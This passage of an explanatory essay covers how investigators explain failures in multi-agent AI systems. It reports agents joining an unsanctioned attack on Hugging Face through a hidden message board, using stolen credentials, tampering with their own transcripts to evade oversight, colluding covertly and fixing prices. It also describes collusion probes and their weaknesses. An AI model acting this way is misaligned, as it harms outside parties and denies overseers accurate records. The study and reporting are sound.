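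Fixed message types look more promising because they could bring part of Rudin's proposal to systems that handle text. The bank could restrict its agent to filling in named fields, such as monthly income and whether the tax record is "present", "absent" or "not searched". A short, published rule would then determine the decision. This would be a concept bottleneck built from separate programs, and a field with only three possible values leaves little room for leakage. A clerk could check each field against the documents, and engineers could write a specification for each part. But the decision couldn't reflect anything without a field, such as a letter explaining that the applicant missed payments because she was ill.

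Limits on dependence also have drawbacks. A regulator could cap the number of banks that use one vendor's agent, or delay when one bank's refusal enters other banks' models. Fewer decisions would then affect one another, so investigators could trace a regional credit shortage more easily. But a cap would lose banks some of the savings from sharing a good system, and a delay would also hold back information that helps them judge risk.

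### Who would pay for legibility?

The main objection to all these designs is that they may not survive competition. If a bank's legible system costs more or is worse at recognising good borrowers, a rival with an opaque system can offer cheaper loans and take its customers. Few borrowers choose a bank for how well it explains refusals, so the bank can't expect to recover the cost from them. Opaque systems can therefore spread even if nobody prefers them.

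The size of the trade-off matters a great deal. No bank would run its agent on a weight-sparse model that needed a hundred times the computing. But for structured data, a scorecard may be as accurate as an opaque model. The difficulty is then for the seller, since Rudin sees no obvious way to make money from three published rules. Sellers of opaque models also don't suffer the full consequences of mistakes. A prisoner may serve a longer sentence because of a typing error in a complicated form, while the company that designed the form is unaffected.

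Rudin therefore suggests that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are. This would be easier to enforce, but a company has little reason to work hard on a model that would make its product unnecessary, so an independent body would be better placed to run the comparison.

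Developers could also share the cost. Rudin proposes paying the creator of an interpretable model a lump sum and releasing the model to the public. A library of concepts could be funded the same way, since it is expensive to build but many developers could use it. The interpretable part would also account for a smaller share of a model's cost if it stayed the same size while the rest grew. Madsen and colleagues calculate that their concept stage would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters, although a more capable model might need more concepts.

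Making AI legible can sometimes pay for itself, because it helps a firm find faults. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* gives the example of a 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. OpenAI's testers had felt something was off before the release, and Goodfire argues that better tools might have helped them trace the problem. Investors evidently see a market for such tools, having put $150 million into Goodfire. But firms have this incentive only for explanations they can use themselves. The bank gains from learning why its agent approves people who default, though it gains much less from telling a baker why she was refused, and may lose if the answer helps her sue.

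Rules about whole systems depend on everyone taking part. If a bank keeps a sound log and its supplier doesn't, an investigator can't trace a decision through the supplier. A common requirement would solve this problem and remove most of the competitive disadvantage, because every firm would bear the cost. It would work best where firms need a licence to operate, as banks do, and less well where customers can easily turn to a foreign or unlicensed lender. Rudin warns that applying a mandate too broadly could discourage companies from building useful systems. Lawmakers would do better to start with decisions such as bail and credit scoring, where mistakes do serious harm and readable models may already be as accurate as opaque ones.

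## How can anyone explain what a whole system of interacting agents did?

Even if the bank, its supplier and every other lender kept reliable logs, somebody would still have to work out from them why a region's bakers could not borrow. Researchers have begun to develop methods for doing this, mostly with small groups of simulated agents. Financial regulators faced the same problem earlier, in a market full of much simpler programs.

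### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. It lost about 600 of those points in five minutes. Within half an hour it had recovered most of the loss.

The two responsible regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, took almost five months to publish an explanation, although the exchanges had recorded the trades. By their account, a fund manager used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to the market's trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised trading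 volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster as other buyers were withdrawing.

The futures exchange's operator objected that the fund manager's orders made up less than 9% of the trading while the program was running. Andrei Kirilenko and other economists who studied the records of individual accounts later concluded that high-frequency traders had made the crash worse but hadn't started it. In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same market, and said he had contributed to the crash. He had placed large sell orders that he intended to cancel, so that other traders would expect prices to fall. The official report had not mentioned him. His guilty plea in 2016 established that he had broken the law, but other researchers doubted that his orders had caused the crash.

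The parties to this dispute mostly agree about who traded what and when, but they disagree about what would have happened if the fund manager had sold more slowly or Sarao had stayed out of the market. Nobody can rerun that afternoon to find out. With AI agents, investigators may have more evidence, because they can sometimes rerun the agents, read what the agents wrote while working, or look at their activations.

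### Finding the agent and the step

The simplest approach is to look for the mistake that made a group of agents fail. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, give an exact definition. An error by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive if:

the original run failed, and the run with that one action corrected would have succeeded

If several errors qualify as decisive, they blame the earliest. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer practical questions, often by searching the web. Three experts spent 84 hours between them reading the logs and marking the decisive errors, and were unsure about 15–30% of their first answers.

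The researchers then asked AI models to find the same errors in three ways. A model could read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time and stop at the first decisive mistake, or repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. The table shows GPT-4o's results, averaged over two kinds of system, with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

| Method | Names the right agent | Names the right step |
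|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

A model that reads the whole log can compare the agents' behaviour, which probably helps it identify the agent responsible for a failure, but it does worse than chance at finding the step responsible. The best method for that task barely beats a random guess. In logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that naming the right agent is easier, because an agent may act many times and picking any of its steps identifies it.

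GPT-4o dates from 2024, so current models may do much better. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best of four AI judges agreed well with people about what category of cause a failure had, though a category is less specific than a step. That judge scored 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The methods were more useful across many failures than for any single one. For one system with several specialised agents, all three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often. That result could help an engineer decide which agent to improve, but it would not tell a loan applicant what went wrong in her own case.

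The definition of a decisive error also includes a choice about whom to blame. In the bakery case, the bank would not have refused the loan if the supplier's agent had written "the search failed" instead of "no record found", or if the bank's own agent had asked what the reply meant. Both errors are decisive, but the supplier gets the blame under this definition because its agent acted first. A court might well decide that checking was the bank's duty.

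Sometimes no agent is to blame. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a chain in which outdated information leads to a plausible but wrong plan, another agent carries out the plan faithfully, and a checker notices too late. It recommends ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding software before blaming an agent, by changing one at a time and seeing whether the failure persists. If the evidence fits several causes equally well, it calls for a verdict of "unresolved". That verdict earns no credit on Who&When, because every log in it has one correct answer.

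### Dividing a crash among hundreds of actions

Many events have no single decisive error. If ten traders each sell a little too much, correcting any one of them may not prevent a crash. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides responsibility for an event among all the actions before it, using Shapley values. SHAP uses the same rule to divide a credit score among an applicant's inputs.

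They tested the method on three simulations in which language models play the people. One is an economy of 10 agents who decide how much to work and consume, another is a market of 10 traders, and the third is a social network of 20 users. For each, the researchers defined a number that measures risk, such as how unpredictable market returns have become, and called it an extreme event when the number passed a threshold. The procedure then has four steps:

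1. Record every action up to the event. In the market this comes to about 270 actions on average.
2. Choose some of the actions to keep, replace the rest with "safe" actions that experts have specified, and run the simulation again to see how high the risk gets.
3. Repeat this for many different selections, and average how much each action adds to the risk. This is the action's Shapley value, φ.
4. Add up the values of all the actions at one time, by one agent or of one type.

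The values add up to the final risk, so the same total can be split in different ways:

final risk = Σ φ(all actions) = Σ (share of each time step) = Σ (share of each agent)

The researchers estimated the values from a sample of 1,000 orders in which the actions might be added. Even with sampling, explaining one crash takes about 270,000 simulated runs. In a test with 4 agents and 5 time steps, which was small enough to calculate the exact values, estimates from samples of this size were usually very close to them.

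In the simulated economy, most of the risk had typically built up well before the event, while in the simulated market and social network it appeared just before. To check the results, the researchers replaced the ten actions with the highest values and ran the simulation again. In the market this cut the risk by 51–78%, depending on which language model played the traders. Replacing ten actions chosen by an AI model that had only read the log, as in Who&When, changed the risk by less than 10% in either direction. The method did less well in the social network, where the risk fell by 9–40%, and in the economy with one of the models, where it fell by only about 1%.

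When the researchers replace an action, they let prices change in response but replay the other agents' original actions. The results therefore assume that the other agents wouldn't have reacted, an assumption that would matter a great deal in a real market. In the regulators' account of the Flash Crash, programs reacting to one another caused the damage, so slower selling by the fund manager would have changed what everyone else did. The check on the ten most important actions makes the same assumption, so it doesn't show what would have happened if the agents had been free to respond.

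Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small group of agents usually drives an extreme event. Their evidence is a Gini coefficient that was often above 0.4. The coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when every agent contributes equally to nearly 1 when one agent contributes everything. But it would also be near 0.4 for groups of this size if each agent's contribution were a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. The averages for the social network were between 0.33 and 0.40, so they are not evidence that a few agents were responsible. The claim has more support in the economy, where some averages were around 0.6.

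Someone also has to decide what the safe action would have been, and a different choice would lead to different Shapley values. In a market simulation, the safe action might be to hold rather than sell. For a bank's agent, the safe alternative to refusing a loan isn't obvious, since approving it carries risks too.

### Combining probes across agents

Agents may also collude without revealing it in their messages. Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, tried to detect this from the agents' activations. They trained a probe on agents told to collude and agents not told to, used it to give every agent in a group a suspicion score, and combined the scores. One way to combine them is to take the highest score. Another is to measure the gap between the most suspicious agents and the rest, which should be large if two agents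 are colluding against the others.

Their benchmark, NARCBench, trains the probes on 50 committee discussions in which some members may secretly push for a particular decision. It then tests them on unfamiliar tasks, including code review and a game of blackjack in which one player counts cards and signals the count to another through ordinary table talk. The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a colluding group scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the blackjack task, the best method for each of four open models reached 0.99–1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the conversation, caught 11 of 20 colluding games even after seeing examples from the probes' training data.

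These figures somewhat overstate what an investigator could expect, because no single way of combining the scores was best on every task and an investigator wouldn't know in advance which to use. The probes also transferred only partly to environments where agents had begun to collude without being told to. This matters because in one of those environments the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 cases, so reading the transcripts would hardly have helped.

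The probes may also have scored highly by detecting the instruction to collude, which every colluder in NARCBench had received and no honest agent had. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested this by adding agents that received the same instruction and refused it. A NARCBench-style probe could not distinguish these refusers from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). Their own best probe separated the two groups with a perfect score of 1.00, but its score fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from what the agents had read.

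Scoring the agents after a vote has another flaw, because a simple rule based on their votes reaches 0.99 without examining any activations. The same rule detects nothing before the vote.

The activations do seem to contain some information about the decision itself. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each choose whether to collude, and trained a probe on their choices. The probe separated those who joined from those who refused with an AUROC of 0.73, even with the instruction removed. When set to flag only 1% of honest discussions, it caught 45% of collusion attempts. Probes also reached an AUROC of 0.995 on agents whose goal came from training rather than a prompt, although the researchers note that the probes might have detected another trace of that training.

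A regulator would need access to the activations of every agent involved. That access is realistic when one company runs all the agents, but the bank's agent and the supplier's agent may come from developers who won't grant it. A regulator also can't tell from a suspicion score what the agents are trying to achieve.

### Asking the agents what happened

Agents that communicate in ordinary language offer a more direct option. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) argues that groups of such agents can be both complex and easy to inspect. In most simulations of social behaviour, the individuals follow simple rules and can't explain what they do. A language-model agent is complicated inside, but an investigator can read its messages and ask it why it acted as it did.

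The paper describes six sources of evidence. Four are familiar from work on single models: the model's behaviour, the inputs that influenced it, the concepts in its activations and its internal circuits. The other two are questioning the agents and studying what they leave in a shared environment, such as files, tools and notes. One example is TerraLingua, a simulated society of agents with limited lifespans, where an AI "anthropologist" writes the society's history from its logs and the objects that earlier agents made.

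Najarro and colleagues argue for an approach but report no experiments, so they don't measure how often such a history would be right. Because self-reports can be unfaithful, they recommend comparing several kinds of evidence. Even an honest agent can describe only what it has seen. The bank's agent could say how it read the supplier's reply, but it couldn't know that other banks' agents were making the same mistake.

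### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately on a cybersecurity test communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed attempt so far to explain a real event of this kind. Two METR employees and an investigator from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

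They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack, so the set was poor evidence of how many agents did not take part in the attack. For the last visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by searching for any agents that had used the board.

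The transcripts didn't record when individual actions took place, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI could supply exact times. They then matched messages to the agents that had written and read them. This gave them a timeline and showed which agents had organised the work. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had at some point received an assignment that originated with that agent, either directly or through others.

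To estimate how much activity their transcripts missed, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. Complete transcripts would have contained all 100. They estimated that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the board's activity, but most of the transcripts had small gaps, so the collection covered only a little over 90% of that activity. With a sample of 100, the second figure could be off by about six percentage points.

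This check works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events. It can't detect messages deleted before OpenAI copied the board, or conversations elsewhere. The investigators saw no successful deletions. They did find some communication elsewhere, which they believe was a small share of the total.

A more serious problem was that some agents had altered their own records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, part of the record did not match what the agent had done. Every method that works from logs depends on their accuracy, and even a tamper-proof log would not necessarily have helped here. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. Larger ones might have been harder to spot, but the investigators thought it unlikely that agents had gone from small tests to perfect concealment without leaving any examples in between.

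### When the analysts are also AI

Three people could not read 1,300 such transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand and didn't always highlight the most important findings. The investigators checked what they could, and caught several errors:

- While preparing an early chart, one analyst left out a large amount of data, which nobody noticed for some time.
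- Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist.
- The search for altered records missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.
- An analyst described an agent's use of stolen credentials and a misleading label without making clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the episode, it suggested that the first might have overstated the concern.

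The last error is the most worrying because it was systematic. METR found that the analysts often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. If their summaries are all biased in the same direction, reading more of them won't correct the overall picture. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no lies in its analysis but weren't confident that they would have caught them.

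For these reasons, they are less confident in this account than in their accounts of simpler incidents, which people can investigate by hand. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But no human team could have covered the same material in the time available, so the realistic alternative was to know much less.

The incident only partly supported the claims that Najarro and colleagues make for language. The agents wrote in words, and their reasoning gave the investigators good evidence about motives. For example, the agents seemed to attack Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. But their messages and reasoning were hard to interpret without a lot of context. The investigators also could not question the model that made up about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

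### When, who, why and what if

The table compares what each method can tell an investigator.

| Method | When did it start? | Who contributed? | Why did they do it? | What if something had been different? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure attribution | Names one step, often wrongly | Names one agent | Can describe the mistake, but not what caused it | Assumes an answer but doesn't test it |
| Shapley attribution | Gives each time step a share | Gives each agent a share | Shows which types of action mattered, but no motives | Tests it in a simulation where the other agents can't react |
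| Combined probes | Can raise an alarm during a discussion | Points to suspicious agents | No | No |
| Questioning agents | Only as far as each agent knows | Only as far as each agent knows | Gives reasons that may be unfaithful | Gives the agent's guess |
| METR's reconstruction | Gives a detailed timeline | Identifies organisers and participants | Finds stated motives, but not how training produced them | Mostly no |

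The methods are best at establishing when something happened and who was involved, which investigators can often do from good records. Explanations of why it happened come mostly from what the agents wrote, and they give the agents' own reasons without explaining where those reasons came from. One OpenAI researcher suggested that the agents may have joined in because their training had rewarded cooperation with other agents, but METR's agreement with OpenAI didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

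The most important question for preventing the next incident is what would have happened if something had been different, and the disputes over the Flash Crash never settled it. Suppose OpenAI wanted to know whether stopping the agent that sent a tenth of the assignments would have prevented the attack. The timeline shows that this agent was important, but other organisers were active too, and one of them might have taken its place. To find out, researchers would need a preserved copy of the model and its surroundings, isolated from the internet. They would also need to rerun the incident many times with and without that agent, because language models don't behave the same way every time. Deactivating the model was probably a sensible precaution, but it left investigators unable to run that experiment.

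## Do explanations of the parts add up to an explanation of the whole?

Suppose investigators could rerun any agent and find out exactly why it took each action. They could have a complete and correct explanation of every agent's actions and still not understand what the whole group did, as a problem about road traffic shows.

### A new road that slows everyone down

In 1968, the mathematician Dietrich Braess found that adding a road to a network can make every journey take longer. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from Start to End through either town A or town B.

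- Through A, the first road takes (cars / 100) minutes and the second always takes 45.
- Through B, the first road always takes 45 minutes and the second takes (cars / 100).

Drivers switch whenever the other route is quicker, so they end up splitting evenly. Each trip then takes:

2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes

Now the government builds a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to go from Start to A, across the link and on to End needs only about 40 minutes, and others soon copy her. The road from Start to A takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 cars on it, so it always beats the 45-minute road to B. In the same way, a driver at A always does better to cross to B than to take the 45-minute road to End. Everyone therefore uses the link, and each trip takes:

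4,000/100 + 0 + 4,000/100 = 80 minutes

A driver who goes back to an old route alone doesn't benefit, because the trip takes 40 + 45 = 85 minutes, according to *Braess's Paradox as a Routing Problem*, a page from HEGL at Heidelberg University.

Before and after the change, the explanation of each driver's choice is that she took the quickest route in the traffic she faced. This explanation is faithful and predicts what she would do if the traffic changed. But 4,000 such explanations don't show why the trip became 15 minutes longer, or that closing the link would make it shorter again. Finding that out requires a model of the roads, the number of drivers and how they respond to one another. Something similar seems to have happened in Stuttgart, where investment in roads in 1969 didn't improve traffic until the city closed a section of new road.

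### Sensible agents and bad results

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar surprises among AI agents. In one experiment, three to eight agents with identical wholesale costs competed to sell goods, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so sellers undercut one another until almost no profit remains. When the agents could talk privately, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they had no direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

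With a perfect account of one seller, an economist could predict how it would respond to any set of rival prices, but not which prices it would face, since those depend on the other sellers. The same seller might have cut its price if a rival had kept undercutting it. To predict that prices would stay high, the economist would also need to know that the rivals responded in the same way and that all of them could see the board.

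In an early version of another experiment, 30 agents built a computer game together. Each opened a branch, a separate line of work on the shared code, and 18 of them named it "mvp-game-loop". An explanation of one agent would have been nearly enough to predict this result. If it showed that an agent in that situation picks this name 60% of the time, we would expect 18 of the 30 to pick it. We would otherwise need to know only that 30 agents started at the same time from the same model.

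In a third experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117, or about one in 20,000. Someone with an account of one agent could have predicted the rapid requests, since they make sense for an agent that wants its own job to get through. But they couldn't have predicted that the system would accept only 117, because that also depended on its capacity and on what the other agents were doing.

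Anthropic gives few details of these experiments, and it expects real-world agents to behave less uniformly because their instructions and developers will differ. The results show that such failures can happen, but not how common they will be.

### Parts alone, and parts with their connections

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, make a general claim about such cases. They argue that the behaviour of a system of agents "cannot be reduced to the sum of component-level explanations", and they give three reasons:

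- Explanations of different components come in different forms. One tool marks the important pixels in an image, another marks important words, and a log lists actions. Nobody can simply add these together.
- Errors travel through time. An agent may misread an image at one step, choose the wrong tool four steps later and fail three steps after that. An explanation of the final step won't mention the image.
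- A system that serves many users at once produces thousands of explanations, and it may be unclear which ones concern the request that failed.

The claim could mean that a failure doesn't follow from the parts alone, which Braess's roads and the job queue support. It could also mean, much more strongly, that a failure doesn't follow even from the parts and their connections together. Braess's example counts against this stronger reading, because the 80-minute travel time follows exactly from the drivers' rule, the map and the delay on each road.

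The three reasons don't establish the stronger claim either. They describe practical problems that better records could reduce. For example, engineers could label every log entry with the request it belonged to. Zhu and colleagues themselves call for tools that trace causes across many steps and translate between kinds of explanation. And if someone had exact copies of every agent, tool, message and random choice, running them together would reproduce the failure. The rerun would include everything that caused the failure, though it might be far too complicated for anyone to follow.

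Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, make the distinction precise with two very simple agents. One sends the number 7 and stops. The other runs a dangerous program if it receives a 7, and otherwise does nothing. Each is harmless alone, but together they are dangerous. If the receiver waits for an 8 instead, the pair is safe. So no list of approved agents can allow every safe pair and exclude every unsafe one.

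This proof concerns verdicts such as "safe when tested alone", which contain less information than explanations. A complete explanation of the receiver would include the fact that a 7 triggers the dangerous program. Anyone who read it alongside an explanation of the sender, and knew the two were connected, would see the danger.

Franco and Gershenson also show that a group of agents with limited memory and running time is in effect one larger agent, so in principle a program could check the whole group. But if each of 20 agents can be in ten states, the group can be in 10²⁰ states. Even when each agent can be checked almost instantly, checking the group can be PSPACE-hard, so nobody knows a method that stays fast as the group grows.

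Sometimes the calculation is easy. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, represents agents by what they can do and by rules for how those abilities combine. For example, if one agent can read customers' files and another can send emails to outsiders, neither can leak a file alone, but together they can. A program can start with all the abilities in a group, add whatever the rules make possible, and repeat until it finds nothing new. This is fast even for large groups, but the guarantee holds only if the list of rules is complete and correct. Of 900 recorded tasks from public benchmarks, 42.6% included a step that needed several abilities at once. Spera works for a company that sells AI systems and has filed a provisional patent on the method.

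Investigators often don't have a complete list of connections. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they coordinated through a message board that wasn't part of the test's design. A diagram of the intended system would have left out the connection that mattered most. For this reason, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system over many rounds, in conditions close to those it will run in. Failures like this take time to develop, so asking each agent a set of questions will usually miss them.

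The behavior of a group of models depends on the models themselves as well as the connections between them. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) calls the pattern of interaction the primary determinant of safety, and reports that changing the order in which models contribute can change the result dramatically. But in another of Anthropic's experiments, the pattern stayed the same and the results varied with the model. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different language, and none initially knew about the others. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 ended with one copy forcing out the others or with no settlement. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce.

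### When explanations do combine

Engineers have long built systems too large for anyone to analyse all at once. One of their methods is assume-guarantee reasoning, in which each component has a contract. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write it as:

⟨A⟩ C ⟨G⟩

This means that component *C* guarantees *G* as long as assumption *A* holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a refund agent that guarantees no refund will exceed the authorised limit, assuming another service supplies valid authorisation data.

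Contracts combine when one component guarantees what the next one assumes. In the bakery case, the supplier could guarantee that its agent replies "no record exists" only after a successful search. The bank's agent could assume this and guarantee that it refuses a loan over missing tax records only when no record exists. If both contracts hold, a failed search can't cause a refusal on those grounds, and nobody has to know how either agent works. If such a refusal happens, at least one party has broken its contract, and an investigator can check which.

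Analysing a system part by part already works for ordinary software. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents propose contracts for individual functions and a conventional program checks them. The system found bugs in real device drivers that were too large for the checker to analyse whole.

Contracts can fail when they depend on each other in a circle. Suppose each of two banks promises to keep lending to bakers as long as the other does. If both stop, neither has broken its promise. Circular promises can still be useful, but someone has to check them together. Adalat and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. The only unsafe outcome is both choosing 1. If each agent has to be safe whatever the other does, both must choose 0, even if the best result needs one of them to choose 1. But if the second agent commits to 0, the first can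 safely choose 1. Their method checks the whole set of promises at once, then gives each agent a list of permitted actions.

Contracts are harder to write for language models, which may respond differently to the same request. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this an open challenge and finds no general method for verifying arbitrary multi-agent systems from their components. Contracts also cover only what their authors thought to include. Every bank could keep its promises about individual applications while the region's bakers remained unable to borrow. To prevent that, someone would have to state a requirement for the region and divide it into promises that each bank could keep, which requires a model of the whole.

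Causal abstraction is a way to tell whether such a model is good enough. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a detailed system if changes to the two have matching effects:

simplified(system after a change) = simple model after the matching change

A traffic model can leave out the drivers' names, motives and thoughts, and keep only the number of cars on each road. If an engineer closes the link in the model, the predicted travel time falls to 65 minutes, and closing the real link should have the same effect. The model then explains the traffic jam better than biographies of all 4,000 drivers would, because it keeps the details that affect travel times. Interpretability researchers run the same kind of test on a single network when they replace its Texas feature with a California one.

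A simple model of the job queue would probably need only how many programs were running, how often they made requests and how many jobs the system could take. It is much less clear what a simple model can leave out when agents persuade one another in words. A model that only counts messages could leave out the content of the one message that changed what hundreds of agents did.

### How errors build up

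So far, the individual explanations have been perfect. Real ones are sometimes wrong, and the risk grows with their number. Suppose an account of a failure links twenty explanations, each with a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that all twenty are right is:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

An account made of twenty explanations, each 95% likely to be correct, is more likely than not to contain a mistake. To be 90% sure of the whole account, each explanation would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If the twenty components form a chain, the nineteen connections between them need explaining too. If those explanations are also 95% reliable, the chance that the whole account is correct falls to about 14%. Not every mistake changes the conclusion, but a reader can't tell which ones do until somebody finds them.

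The calculation changes if the explanations share errors, as they might when one AI model writes them all. In every row of the table, each explanation is 95% reliable, and only the correlation between errors varies. In the middle row, there is a 4% chance of a flaw that spoils every explanation, and any other errors are independent.

| Pattern of errors | All twenty right | All twenty wrong |
|---|---|---|
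| Independent | 36% | Almost never |
| Partly shared | 78% | 4% |
| Completely shared | 95% | 5% |

When explanations of the parts tend to be right or wrong together, the whole account is more likely to be fully correct, but it can also be wrong throughout. Independent errors tend to produce contradictions that investigators can notice, whereas twenty explanations with the same flaw may all agree. METR's investigators ran into a version of this problem when their AI analysts repeatedly adopted the point of view of the agents under study.

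Agents built on the same model can also fail together, so Bengio and colleagues recommend testing across deployments that share models, tools or infrastructure.

A second checker helps only if it can make different mistakes from the first. If two checkers are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same explanation 0.25% of the time. If the second checker is a copy that makes all the same mistakes, both will be wrong 5% of the time.

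## Are some systems impossible to explain briefly?

A correct account of a whole system is of little use if nobody can follow it. An exact copy of the region's banks and their agents would be as hard to understand as the originals. This illustrates Bonini's paradox, that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. The paradox is named after Charles Bonini, a business professor who published a simulation of a firm in 1963. The usual remedy is to leave details out, as a traffic model leaves out the drivers' names. But the physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems have no shorter model that gives the same results.

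### Two rules for a row of cells

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells that hold a 0 or a 1 and all change at once. A cell's new value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three values have eight possible combinations, and a rule gives the cell's new value for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. The table shows three of them, each named after the number its table row forms in binary.

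| Left, own and right values | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 90 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rule 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Rule 90 sets each cell to the exclusive-or (⊕) of its neighbours, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. After two steps, the value of cell *n* is:

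[old(n − 2) ⊕ old(n)] ⊕ [old(n) ⊕ old(n + 2)] = old(n − 2) ⊕ old(n + 2)

The middle cell appears twice and cancels out, so two steps are equivalent to one step with neighbours two places away. Repeated doubling gives four steps, then eight, and ten doublings give 1,024. A cell's value after 1,024 steps is therefore the exclusive-or of the two cells 1,024 places to either side of it in the starting row. Other numbers of steps take a few jumps, so 1,000 steps can be covered in six jumps of 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8.

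Rule 30 sets each cell to left ⊕ (own OR right), where OR gives 1 if at least one of the two is 1. The OR prevents the cancellation, and nobody knows a comparable shortcut. The obvious way to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps is to update every cell that could affect it, which takes just over a million updates.

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome faster than running it step by step. He thinks such processes are common in nature, and that this is why scientists struggle to model complex systems.

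### What is proved and what is conjectured

Wolfram based this view on numerical experiments, which led him to suggest that most automata with random-looking or complicated behaviour are irreducible. The evidence for Rule 30 is that its output looks random and nobody has found a shortcut, but neither fact proves that it is irreducible. Rule 90 also looks disordered when it starts from a random row, yet it has a shortcut that fits on one line.

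The definition is also a problem. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld call it somewhat loose in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, because it isn't always clear how to compare running times on different machines.

More is certain about Rule 110, which is universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. Some questions about it are therefore undecidable, so no program can answer them correctly in every case. For example, no program can tell for every starting row of a universal automaton whether the pattern will eventually die out. Such a program could also tell whether any computer program will ever stop, which Alan Turing proved impossible. Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of no other elementary rule that anyone had proved irreducible.

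Even this result covers only what happens eventually. Anyone can still find the state after a million steps by running the rule. Certain patterns can never appear in Rule 110 after the first few steps, so a program that updates the row in blocks of 21 cells can leave them out and use a table about 3% of the full size. This reduces the work by a constant factor but doesn't let the program skip to the end.

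### Zooming out

Physicists can predict a system's overall behavior without predicting every detail. An office contains about 10²⁵ air molecules, and according to *Prediction* (2010), each one's path becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The room's temperature is still easy to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether irreducible automata also become predictable at a coarser level of detail.

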